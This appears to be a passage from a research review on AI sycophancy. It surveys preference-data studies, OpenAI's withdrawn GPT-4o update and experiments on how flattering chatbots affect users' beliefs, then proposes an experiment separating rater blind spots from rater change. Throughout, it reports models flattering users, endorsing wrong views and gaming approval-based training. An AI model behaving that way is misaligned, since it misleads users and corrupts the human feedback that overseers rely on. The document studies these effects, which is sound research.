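Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of a feature, −1 if B does and 0 if neither does. Each α is the weight of that feature, and σ converts the total into a probability. The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

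Agreement is not always a fault, because the user may be right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, accounted for this in three datasets of human choices, including the one Sharma and colleagues had used. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit agreement.

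| Source of the choices | Preferred answer agreed more | Equal | Preferred answer agreed less | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 points |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment, raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer 59% of the time in the first two collections and 52% in the third. The gap was often largest where the user deserved agreement. For mistaken moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23 points in Chatbot Arena, 3 among the crowdworkers and −2 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the procedures put people in different roles, since Arena visitors may just pick the answer they like. A developer therefore can't assume that all raters favor undeserved agreement to the same degree.

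These data also don't show when people acquired the preference. It may well predate chatbots, but Anthropic's regular crowdworkers had spent weeks talking with its models before making some of these choices.

Chatbots still flatter people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini without special instructions. It sided with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. When a simulated user repeatedly defended a wrong answer, its final accuracy was 60%, compared with 82% when it was told to put accuracy first. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before a question increased inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points across 14 models.

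### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and the company did not report how much each change contributed.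 In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

In OpenAI's tests before the release, the new version did well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' reactions.

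OpenAI tracked thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Like the hearts in Meta's test, these could rise whether or not the update changed anyone's beliefs. Companies usually assign people to versions at random in such tests, so OpenAI could easily have added a question about beliefs, such as how confident users of each version were about a decision they had discussed.

### Conviction and approval after one exchange

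In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues recorded beliefs and approval together in three experiments with 2,405 people in the US.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the person describing the dispute to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported that person or agreed with the forum. One, with 804 people, also varied whether the reply had a warm or a machine-like tone. The other, with 801, varied whether participants were told that a human or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which was instructed either to endorse or to condemn what they had done.

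Afterwards, participants rated how right they had been (or, in the imagined disputes, how right the person was), whether they would apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and what they thought of the reply or chatbot. The table shows the estimated difference between the supportive and critical versions, on scales of about seven points.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied | Imagined dispute, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
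|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Trust in its ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. After a supportive reply, participants were also less likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person in the dispute (50%, compared with 75% after a critical reply).

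The same people therefore rated flattery higher and were more convinced afterward that they were right. The forum's verdict is a rough gold label for the imagined disputes, so the supportive reply moved people away from the accepted answer. The real conflicts have no such label, and some participants may have been right.

The experiments don't show how much of the difference flattery caused, because they compared flattery with criticism. The 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues includes the critical chatbot's instructions, which were to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". In the live chats, people rated their own rightness at about 5.2 after flattery and 4.2 after criticism. The researchers didn't ask for a rating before the conversation, and they had no neutral group because people often took neutral replies as approval. The gap could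 therefore come entirely from flattery raising people's ratings, entirely from criticism lowering them, or from both.

### Flattery compared with a neutral chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared flattering, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o. Most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal dilemmas with one of these versions over three weeks, while a control group used none of them. The researchers used a second language model to remove leftover praise from the neutral version's replies. People in the chatbot groups had 12 conversations each, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier ones.

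People who talked with the flattering version felt more certain of their views than those who talked with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who talked with the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. These results suggest that criticism may account for part of the gap Cheng and colleagues found. They do not directly contradict that finding, because feeling certain and blaming someone else are different from feeling in the right.

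The flattered group's certainty also didn't build up over the three weeks, but their feeling that the chatbot understood them grew. In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

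One result resembles a change in the raters themselves. The flattered group was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although it spent no less time with other people. The chatbot took no part in those interactions, so people may have begun to hold their friends to a higher standard. The effect was small, the analysis was exploratory, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not ask participants to judge another model's answers.

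Naveed and Fain assigned each of 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, which ranged from one told to put accuracy first to one told to agree even when the user was wrong. Each person discussed three policies with the chatbot, such as a four-day working week. They reported their opinion and confidence before and after each conversation, and also rated the chatbot. On five-point scales, people rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust than the version without special instructions.

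Despite these differences in approval, people changed their opinions about equally often with every version, in 36–39% of discussions. This is only weak evidence that the version didn't affect opinions, because the percentages include changes in any direction and, with about 150 discussions per version, the margin of error for a difference between versions is at least 11 percentage points. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but the overall difference between versions was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

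The two sycophantic versions also scored no higher than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary one was already so agreeable. The accuracy-first version may have sounded colder, so its lower ratings don't show that people objected to disagreement itself.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used a task that, unlike a policy question, has a right answer. In it, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule. Those who worked with an ordinary chatbot did about as badly as those who received feedback designed to confirm their guesses. People who saw random examples found the rule far more often. Agreeable feedback can therefore keep people from correcting a false belief they already held, and a study that measures only changes in belief would miss this effect.

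### Flattery and persuasion in spoken conversations

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate the arguments a chatbot makes from the way it treats the user. In the study, 616 people in the UK rated whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after the experiment. Two distractor questions, on social media and climate change, made people less likely to fix on their first answer. Three of the four groups then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while the fourth recorded their views without an AI.

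| Condition | Change relative to the group without an AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o argued that feminism has not gone far enough | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" |
| GPT-4o had no assigned position | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" |
| GPT-4o argued that feminism has gone too far | 0.38 points towards "too far" |

A language model classified a conversation as sycophantic if the chatbot reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge. It gave this label to 98% of conversations without an assigned position and 87% of those in each of the other two groups. Sycophancy was not associated with a change of opinion, but people who had sycophantic conversations felt that the chatbot agreed with them more, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive.

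This is the clearest sign that flattery can raise approval without changing opinions, but it has two weaknesses. First, only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The estimated effect of sycophancy on opinion was −0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.54 to 0.44, so an effect as large as that of the chatbot with no assigned position is still possible. Second, Frantzi and colleagues did not assign sycophancy at random. GPT-4o may have flattered some kinds of people more than others, and those people may have enjoyed the conversation for other reasons.

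An average could also hide an effect, because flattery should push people on each side further towards the view they already hold, and these opposite shifts could cancel out. The researchers found no significant evidence that the association depended on people's starting opinions.

### Did the changed belief raise the rating?

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, flattery raised both conviction and approval, but people may not have rated the chatbot higher because they had become surer of themselves. They may have enjoyed the praise and separately believed it. Ratings can also rise without conviction rising. In one of the experiments, telling participants that a human had written the reply raised its quality rating by 0.64 points but had no significant effect on how right they felt.

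Researchers often approach this question with mediation analysis, which divides an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the rest. Let T be 1 for people who met the flattering chatbot and 0 for the others, let M be their belief afterwards, and let Y be their rating. The simplest version fits two equations:

M = m₀ + a × T + error

Y = y₀ + c × T + b × M + error

The product *a* × *b* is the part of the effect that the analysis attributes to belief, and *c* is the remainder. Random assignment to the chatbots justifies treating *a* as a causal effect, but not *b*, because beliefs were not assigned. Treating *b* as causal requires assuming that belief and rating have no other shared cause among people who used the same chatbot, and that people's opinion of the chatbot does not influence their belief.

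Both assumptions are doubtful here. Feeling understood may lead a person both to accept the chatbot's verdict and to rate it highly. A person may also believe the verdict because the chatbot impressed them. Cheng and colleagues found that support affected conviction more among people who thought its source was objective.

A hypothetical example shows how large the error can be. Suppose flattery makes people feel one point more understood, and each point of that feeling raises their conviction by one point and their rating by half a point. Conviction itself has no effect on the rating. Flattery therefore raises ratings by 0.5 points in total. If the feeling varies between people as much as everything else that affects conviction combined, the analysis will find a = 1 and b = 0.25. It will attribute 0.25 points, half the total, to a change of belief that had no effect on ratings.

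Ibrahim and colleagues used mediation analysis to explain why the flattered group became more inclined to seek advice from the AI relative to friends and family. They attributed 59% of the effect to feeling understood, 48% to finding the conversations helpful and 34% to positive feelings. These shares total 141%, so they must overlap. Increased certainty did not explain the preference. This counts against the idea that changed beliefs drive approval, but the conclusion rests on the same assumptions.

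Measuring belief before asking for the rating would help show which came first, but it wouldn't remove causes that the two share. A longer study wouldn't either. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a four-week randomised experiment with 981 people, in which those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavier use.

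A better experiment would randomly assign the change of belief separately from the flattery. Participants could imagine being in a dispute, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Half would first read a one-sided argument that they were in the right, which would contain no praise and come from a source other than the chatbot. The other half would read an unrelated text of the same length. Everyone would then rate a fixed reply that either agreed with them or criticised them. The ratings below are invented.

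| Text read first | Agreeing reply | Critical reply | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 5.0 | 4.4 | 0.6 |
| One-sided argument | 5.3 | 4.1 | 1.2 |

The gap of 0.6 in the first row reflects a preference for agreement that people had before anyone tried to change their belief. The argument doubles the gap although the replies are identical, so the changed belief must have affected the ratings. If ratings vary as much as they did in the live chats of Cheng and colleagues, a study would need about 700 people for an 80% chance of detecting this increase.

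The researchers would need to check that the argument changed people's beliefs and didn't just improve their mood. Beliefs formed by reading a single text may also differ from those formed in a conversation about a person's own life.

If the gap did not widen, a chatbot would gain nothing from making people surer of themselves, though training on ratings could still make them surer as a side effect.

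## What the studies share, and an experiment that would measure both failures

Each of the main experiments on approval, persuasion and flattery leaves out something that another includes. In the table, "judged other items" means that people who had worked with the AI later judged something it had not commented on.

| Study | AI | People | Gold labels | Beliefs recorded first | Judged other items | Later follow-up | Failure it could detect |
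|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Trained on a reward model | None | True by definition | No | No | No | Blind spots |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Trained on an AI verifier | None | Panel of stronger models | No | No | No | Blind spots |
| Wen and colleagues | Trained on stand-ins for approval | Real | Yes | No | No | No | Blind spots |
| Williams and colleagues | Trained on thumbs ratings | Simulated | Set by the simulation | No | No | No | Blind spots and fixed preferences |
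| Glickman and Sharot | Trained to predict labels, or scripted | Real | In most tasks | Yes | Yes | No | Rater change |
| Vicente and Matute | Scripted | Real | Yes | No, but had a control group | Yes | No | Rater change |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Prompted, with some replies selected for belief change | Real | For factual claims only | Yes | No | One month | Change in the belief discussed |
| Costello and colleagues | Prompted | Real | Automated fact-checks | Yes | Yes, other theories | No | Change in beliefs |
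| Akbulut and colleagues | Prompted | Real | No | Yes | No | No | Change in the belief discussed |
| Cheng and colleagues | Prompted | Real | Forum verdicts, in two of three experiments | No | No | No | A gap in belief and approval, but not its source |

The researchers who trained a model on approval, or on a proxy for it, did not record what raters believed beforehand or test them on anything else afterwards. Those who recorded beliefs used an AI that was prompted, scripted or trained for another purpose. So none of the experiments shows whether training on approval makes a model's outputs more likely to change people.

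Combining figures from different rows would not fill this gap, because a false positive rate from a three-minute reading task and a shift in judgments of faces have no common scale. The studies also involved different people and AI systems.

The standard training method also gives developers little reason to collect the missing data. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe it, fitting a reward model treats disagreement among raters as noise around one fixed preference. If the preference were fixed, it would not matter when someone gave a rating or what they had seen before.

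### Standards that move on their own

Raters' standards can shift even when the models they judge stay the same. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena comparing models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters saw two anonymous answers and could pick one, call a tie or mark both as bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month.

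New voters replacing old ones cannot fully explain this, because the share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voters. People who joined later were also harsher from their first recorded vote. Preferences between the two answers were steadier, with no trend in the stronger model's share of decisive votes in 2024.

The voters wrote their own questions, which may have become harder in ways that the researchers' controls missed. The researchers also identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Without gold labels, nobody knows whether the harsher votes were more accurate.

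Such a drift towards strictness could hide the effect of a model that made its raters more lenient. At the 2024 rate of 1.91 points a month, four months of drift would total almost 8 points.

Standards can also drift the other way. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), participants rated ideas in two waves. The AI's ideas scored 0.29 points higher in the second wave, but the score for an unchanged human idea also rose, by 0.44. After the researchers subtracted each person's drift, no gain remained (−0.16 points, 95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). The interval is wide enough to include a real improvement, and the correction depends on a single unchanged idea.

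Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift on Chatbot Arena by estimating it from votes on other models, reducing the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Anchor items can be used to remove drift in an experiment if they require the same kind of judgment as the outputs being rated. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers differed in severity on questions of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, but hardly at all on whether a video had frozen. That study could not detect a drift that its reviewers shared, which would have looked like a change in the AI agent.

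### One experiment for both failures

The experiment needs one model, saved before and after training on approval. The ratings for that training should come from people outside the experiment, so that any weakness the trained version exploits in the experiment's raters is one that many people share.

Suppose all the questions concern an invented housing code. The right answers follow from its text, so the gold labels exist before either version of the model writes anything. During training, the model and the reward model should both have the complete code, unlike in the reading experiment that Chandna and colleagues re-examined. Each of their training runs with full texts took about three days on eight Nvidia A100 processors, so the raters would probably cost more than the training.

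The procedure has four stages:

1. Everyone studies the code. Half of them, chosen at random, then answer questions about what it says and judge a first set of anchor items.
2. The researchers randomly assign everyone to one of three groups for five hours of work over a week. One group asks the old model questions and rates its answers, another does the same with the new model, and the third transcribes old letters without any AI. Nobody learns which answers were right.
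3. The next day, everyone answers belief questions that come with no AI output, then judges anchor items, and finally judges wrong outputs from both models, mixed with correct ones in random order.
4. A month later, everyone answers new versions of the belief questions and judges another matched set of anchors.

In the third stage, raters see the models' outputs last, so that the unexposed raters complete everything else before any exposure. The belief questions should cover both rules that the models discussed with raters and rules that they never mentioned. The two models' wrong outputs should answer the same questions and, where possible, give the same wrong answer.

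Five hours is a guess at how much exposure is enough. Glickman and Sharot found a shift within one session, but on Chatbot Arena, voters who saw a stronger model in one comparison were no harsher in their next verdict. Finding no effect after a week of work would not rule out an effect after months.

### Why one group works with the old model

People who spend a week rating answers may get better at it, grow tired of it or come to trust chatbots more, whichever model they work with. Comparing the new-model group with people who saw no AI would mix these changes with the effect of approval training.

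Suppose practice lowers raters' acceptance of wrong answers by 5 percentage points, and working with the new model raises it by 8. If raters with no exposure accept 40% of the old model's errors, those who worked with the old model accept 35%, and those who worked with the new model accept 43%. The difference between the two exposed groups is the correct 8 points, whereas a comparison with the unexposed raters would show only 3 because practice offsets the other 5.

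This works if both models give raters the same practice and tire them equally. That may not be true, because the trained model in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment wrote code that was harder to read, and such code may be more tiring to check.

The old model may change raters too, so comparing only the two exposed groups would miss any change they share. Comparing them with the group without AI can reveal that change. Practice might make people stricter, but it should not lead them to believe that a spoken promise overrides a written lease.

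### What each explanation predicts

The figures below are invented. Each pair shows the percentage of wrong outputs that raters accept, first for the old model and then for the new one.

| Explanation | No exposure | Worked with old model | Worked with new model | Anchor items and belief questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind spots only | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 | No difference between groups |
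| Rater change only | 40 / 40 | 40 / 40 | 48 / 48 | Shift in the new-model group |
| Both | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 | 48 / 72 | Shift in the new-model group |
| Practice only | 40 / 40 | 35 / 35 | 35 / 35 | Both exposed groups catch more errors on the anchors |
| Fatigue from rating only | 40 / 40 | 45 / 45 | 45 / 45 | Both exposed groups accept more anchors, but not a month later |
| Blind spots, and raters learn the new model's tricks | 40 / 60 | 40 / 60 | 40 / 50 | No difference between groups |

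Real results would combine several of these rows. The rise among people with no exposure measures blind spots. The measure of rater change is how much the two exposed groups differ on the old model's outputs, the anchors and the belief questions.

The belief questions also separate a false belief from general leniency, because leniency should not change raters' answers to them. Scoring those answers against the code would show whether the new model had instead made raters more accurate, for example by explaining a rule they had misread.

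### How many raters

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the number of independent judgments needed in each cell is about

n = 7.84 × (sum of p × (1 − p) over the cells compared) / (difference)²

Here p is the acceptance rate in a cell, and 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For the difference between 40% and 48%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.240 + 0.250) / 0.08² ≈ 600.

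The 4-point interaction between exposure and the new outputs is half as large and is estimated from all four cells, so detecting it takes about 4,560 judgments per cell.

If each rater judges 20 wrong outputs from each model, and the within-rater correlation is 0.05, these numbers must be multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95.

| Comparison | Difference | Independent judgments per cell | After multiplying by 1.95 | Raters per group |
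|---|---|---|---|---|
| New against old outputs, no exposure (60% and 40%) | 20 points | 94 | 183 | 10 |
| Exposure, new outputs (72% and 60%) | 12 | 240 | 469 | 24 |
| Exposure, old outputs (48% and 40%) | 8 | 600 | 1,170 | 59 |
| Interaction | 4 | 4,560 | 8,890 | 445 |

Detecting blind spots therefore takes few raters, while detecting the interaction takes more than seven times as many as detecting the shift on old outputs. The last row may overstate the number needed. Each rater judges both models, so leniency that applies equally to both cancels out when researchers subtract one rate from the other. If all the correlation within raters came from such leniency, about 217 raters per group would be enough.

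Each rater would judge 40 correct and 40 wrong outputs, which would take four hours at three minutes each. Three groups of 59 raters would need about 700 hours of testing, and three groups of 445 more than 5,300, not counting the week of exposure. Wen and colleagues used 150 hours in total. A sensible first experiment would aim to detect the 8-point shift and use the belief questions, not the interaction, to look for false beliefs that favour the new model.

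Forty of the 80 outputs would come from the new model, so raters in the unexposed group would not stay unexposed for long. Asking each rater to judge only five of each model's errors reduces this problem and lowers the multiplier to 1.2. But each group then needs 144 raters, and every additional rater in the exposed groups has to spend a week with a model. The outputs should also cover several hundred questions, because one unusually convincing wrong answer could distort the results from a small set.

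Having each person work with one model and then the other would fail here, although it would require fewer raters. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows that averaging the two periods gives an estimate that differs from the true effect by half the difference between the two treatments' carryover. If the new model's 8-point effect lasted completely into the second period and the old model left no effect, the estimate would be 4 points, missing half the effect because it lasted. A statistical test for carryover helps little because it typically has less power than the test for the effect itself. When the researchers added an artificial carryover to real data, the test did not detect it.

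### Asking for beliefs first

Stating a belief beforehand may affect a person's later answers. Richard Solomon's 1949 four-group design checks for this by giving the first test to only half of the treated people and half of the untreated people. The first stage of the experiment applies the same idea to all three groups.

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) compared designs in six studies and found that asking the outcome question before the treatment as well as after tended to give the same results with more precision. In a larger test, *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler, 2025) repeated six political science experiments with 13,163 US adults and randomly varied whether people answered more than once. Measuring people twice reduced effects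 by about 20% on average, which suggests some bias, but it also roughly halved the standard errors.

This trade-off is usually worthwhile. An 8-point effect would appear as 6.4 points, but it would be easier to detect with half the random error. The gain applies to the belief questions, and perhaps to the anchors, but not to verdicts on the models' outputs, which raters see only once. Extra survey content between the two measurements did not reduce the bias, so a week's gap may not remove it either.

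Comparing the half of the raters who skip the first questions with the half who answer them would reveal only a large distortion. Detecting a reduction from 8 points to 6.4, a difference of 1.6, would take about six times as many judgments as detecting the 4-point interaction.

The experiment also needs a comparison group, even with a first measurement. According to PPC Land, Libby Jenke and Gary King found that about 23% of people answer an identical question differently within the same survey, so some apparent changes of belief would occur in all three groups.

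### Guessing what the researchers want

Raters may suspect that the experiment is about being misled and try to produce the result they think the researchers expect. Mummolo and Peterson's *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018) tested for this behavior by telling some participants the study's aim. Across five surveys with more than 12,000 people, knowing the aim did not change the results. Paying participants to give the expected answers changed the results only in some cases and had no detectable effect on average.

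Small demand effects can matter in an experiment designed to detect small differences. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed what people believed the researchers wanted in 11 tasks, and estimated bounds on the resulting effect that averaged 0.13 standard deviations. For an acceptance rate near 40%, that would be about 6 percentage points, close to the 8-point shift in the example. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* found that strong hints could not remove or reverse a real effect, but in large online samples they could create an apparent effect where there was none.

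In the proposed experiment, raters' guesses about the aim would distort the main result only if they differed between the two exposed groups. Those groups have the same instructions and tasks, and neither the raters nor the staff should know who has which model. Raters who spent the week transcribing letters can easily tell that their work was different, so comparisons with them are less reliable.

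### Drop-out and faulty gold labels

Drop-out could make the groups differ at the follow-up. Suppose 15% of the new-model group miss it, and the rest accept 48% of the wrong anchors. If everyone had stayed, the rate could have been anywhere from 41% (0.85 × 48) to 56% (0.85 × 48 + 15). The lower figure would remove almost all of an 8-point shift. Researchers should report this range and pay much of the fee at the follow-up. The test on the day after exposure will usually lose fewer people, so researchers should base the main conclusion on it.

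Faulty gold labels cause a different problem. If labellers share the raters' blind spots, they will mark some wrong outputs as correct, and the analysis will leave out the most convincing errors. Suppose the new model gives 100 wrong answers and 30 of them also fool the labellers. Raters accept 90% of those 30 and 60% of the other 70. The true false positive rate is 69%, but the researchers would calculate 60% from the 70 errors they know about.

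Labels that existed before the model wrote its answers avoid one version of this problem, because the model cannot have persuaded the labellers. The reading task used by Wen and colleagues had such labels. But people who misread a passage in the same way would still agree on the wrong answer, so a program should derive the correct answers from the housing code wherever possible.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that doesn't use a judge. They have the model write answers with the grading rubric in view, then calculate how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In their four training runs, this measure followed the stronger panel's scores closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak verifier, it stopped improving partway through training, while the verifier's own scores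 kept rising. Researchers could use the measure to choose a version of the new model saved after that point. It cannot replace gold labels, because a model can learn everything in a rubric and still make errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Exposing people on purpose

The experiment would deliberately give people an AI that might leave them with false beliefs or lower standards. Paid raters face similar exposure in their ordinary work, which is an argument for allowing the experiment, but researchers who expect a harm have a duty to limit and repair it.

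Researchers can be fairly open with raters about the risk. Mummolo and Peterson conclude that hiding a study's aim may often be unnecessary. Before raters agree to take part, researchers could tell them that some answers will be wrong, that the AI may influence their views, and that they will receive corrections at the end. Raters do not need to know which model they have.

The invented housing code also limits the harm, since a false belief about it should not cost anyone a deposit. But people may still apply one of its rules to a real lease. Beliefs about an invented code may change more easily than beliefs about real life, so the experiment could overstate the effect on raters who know their subject.

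A general explanation at the end is probably not enough to correct raters' beliefs. In the autocomplete experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, telling people afterwards that the tool was biased did not reduce the shift in their opinions, whereas Costello and colleagues reversed false beliefs with a conversation that rebutted the specific claims. Raters may also be unable to say what needs correcting. In the experiments by Jordan and colleagues, half of the people whose answers changed reported that their views had stayed about the same. The researchers should therefore use each rater's answers to the belief questions to find which rules that rater has wrong, explain those rules and ask the questions again.

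Lower standards may be harder to correct than false beliefs. Telling people that they have become lenient does not restore their old cutoff, and none of the experiments on flattery or persuasion tested a way to restore it. Practice on anchor items with the right answers shown might help.

Correcting raters the day after exposure would erase the lasting change that the follow-up is meant to measure. The researchers could correct a random half of each group immediately and the rest a month later, then compare the two halves at the follow-up to see how much the correction had undone. With real medical or financial questions, a month's delay would be hard to justify.

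People who rate AI outputs for a living need extra protection, because a lasting change could affect their later work and the models trained on it. Researchers should recruit outside the teams that supply training data. If that is impossible, raters should return to those teams only after their verdicts on anchor items match those of the unexposed group.
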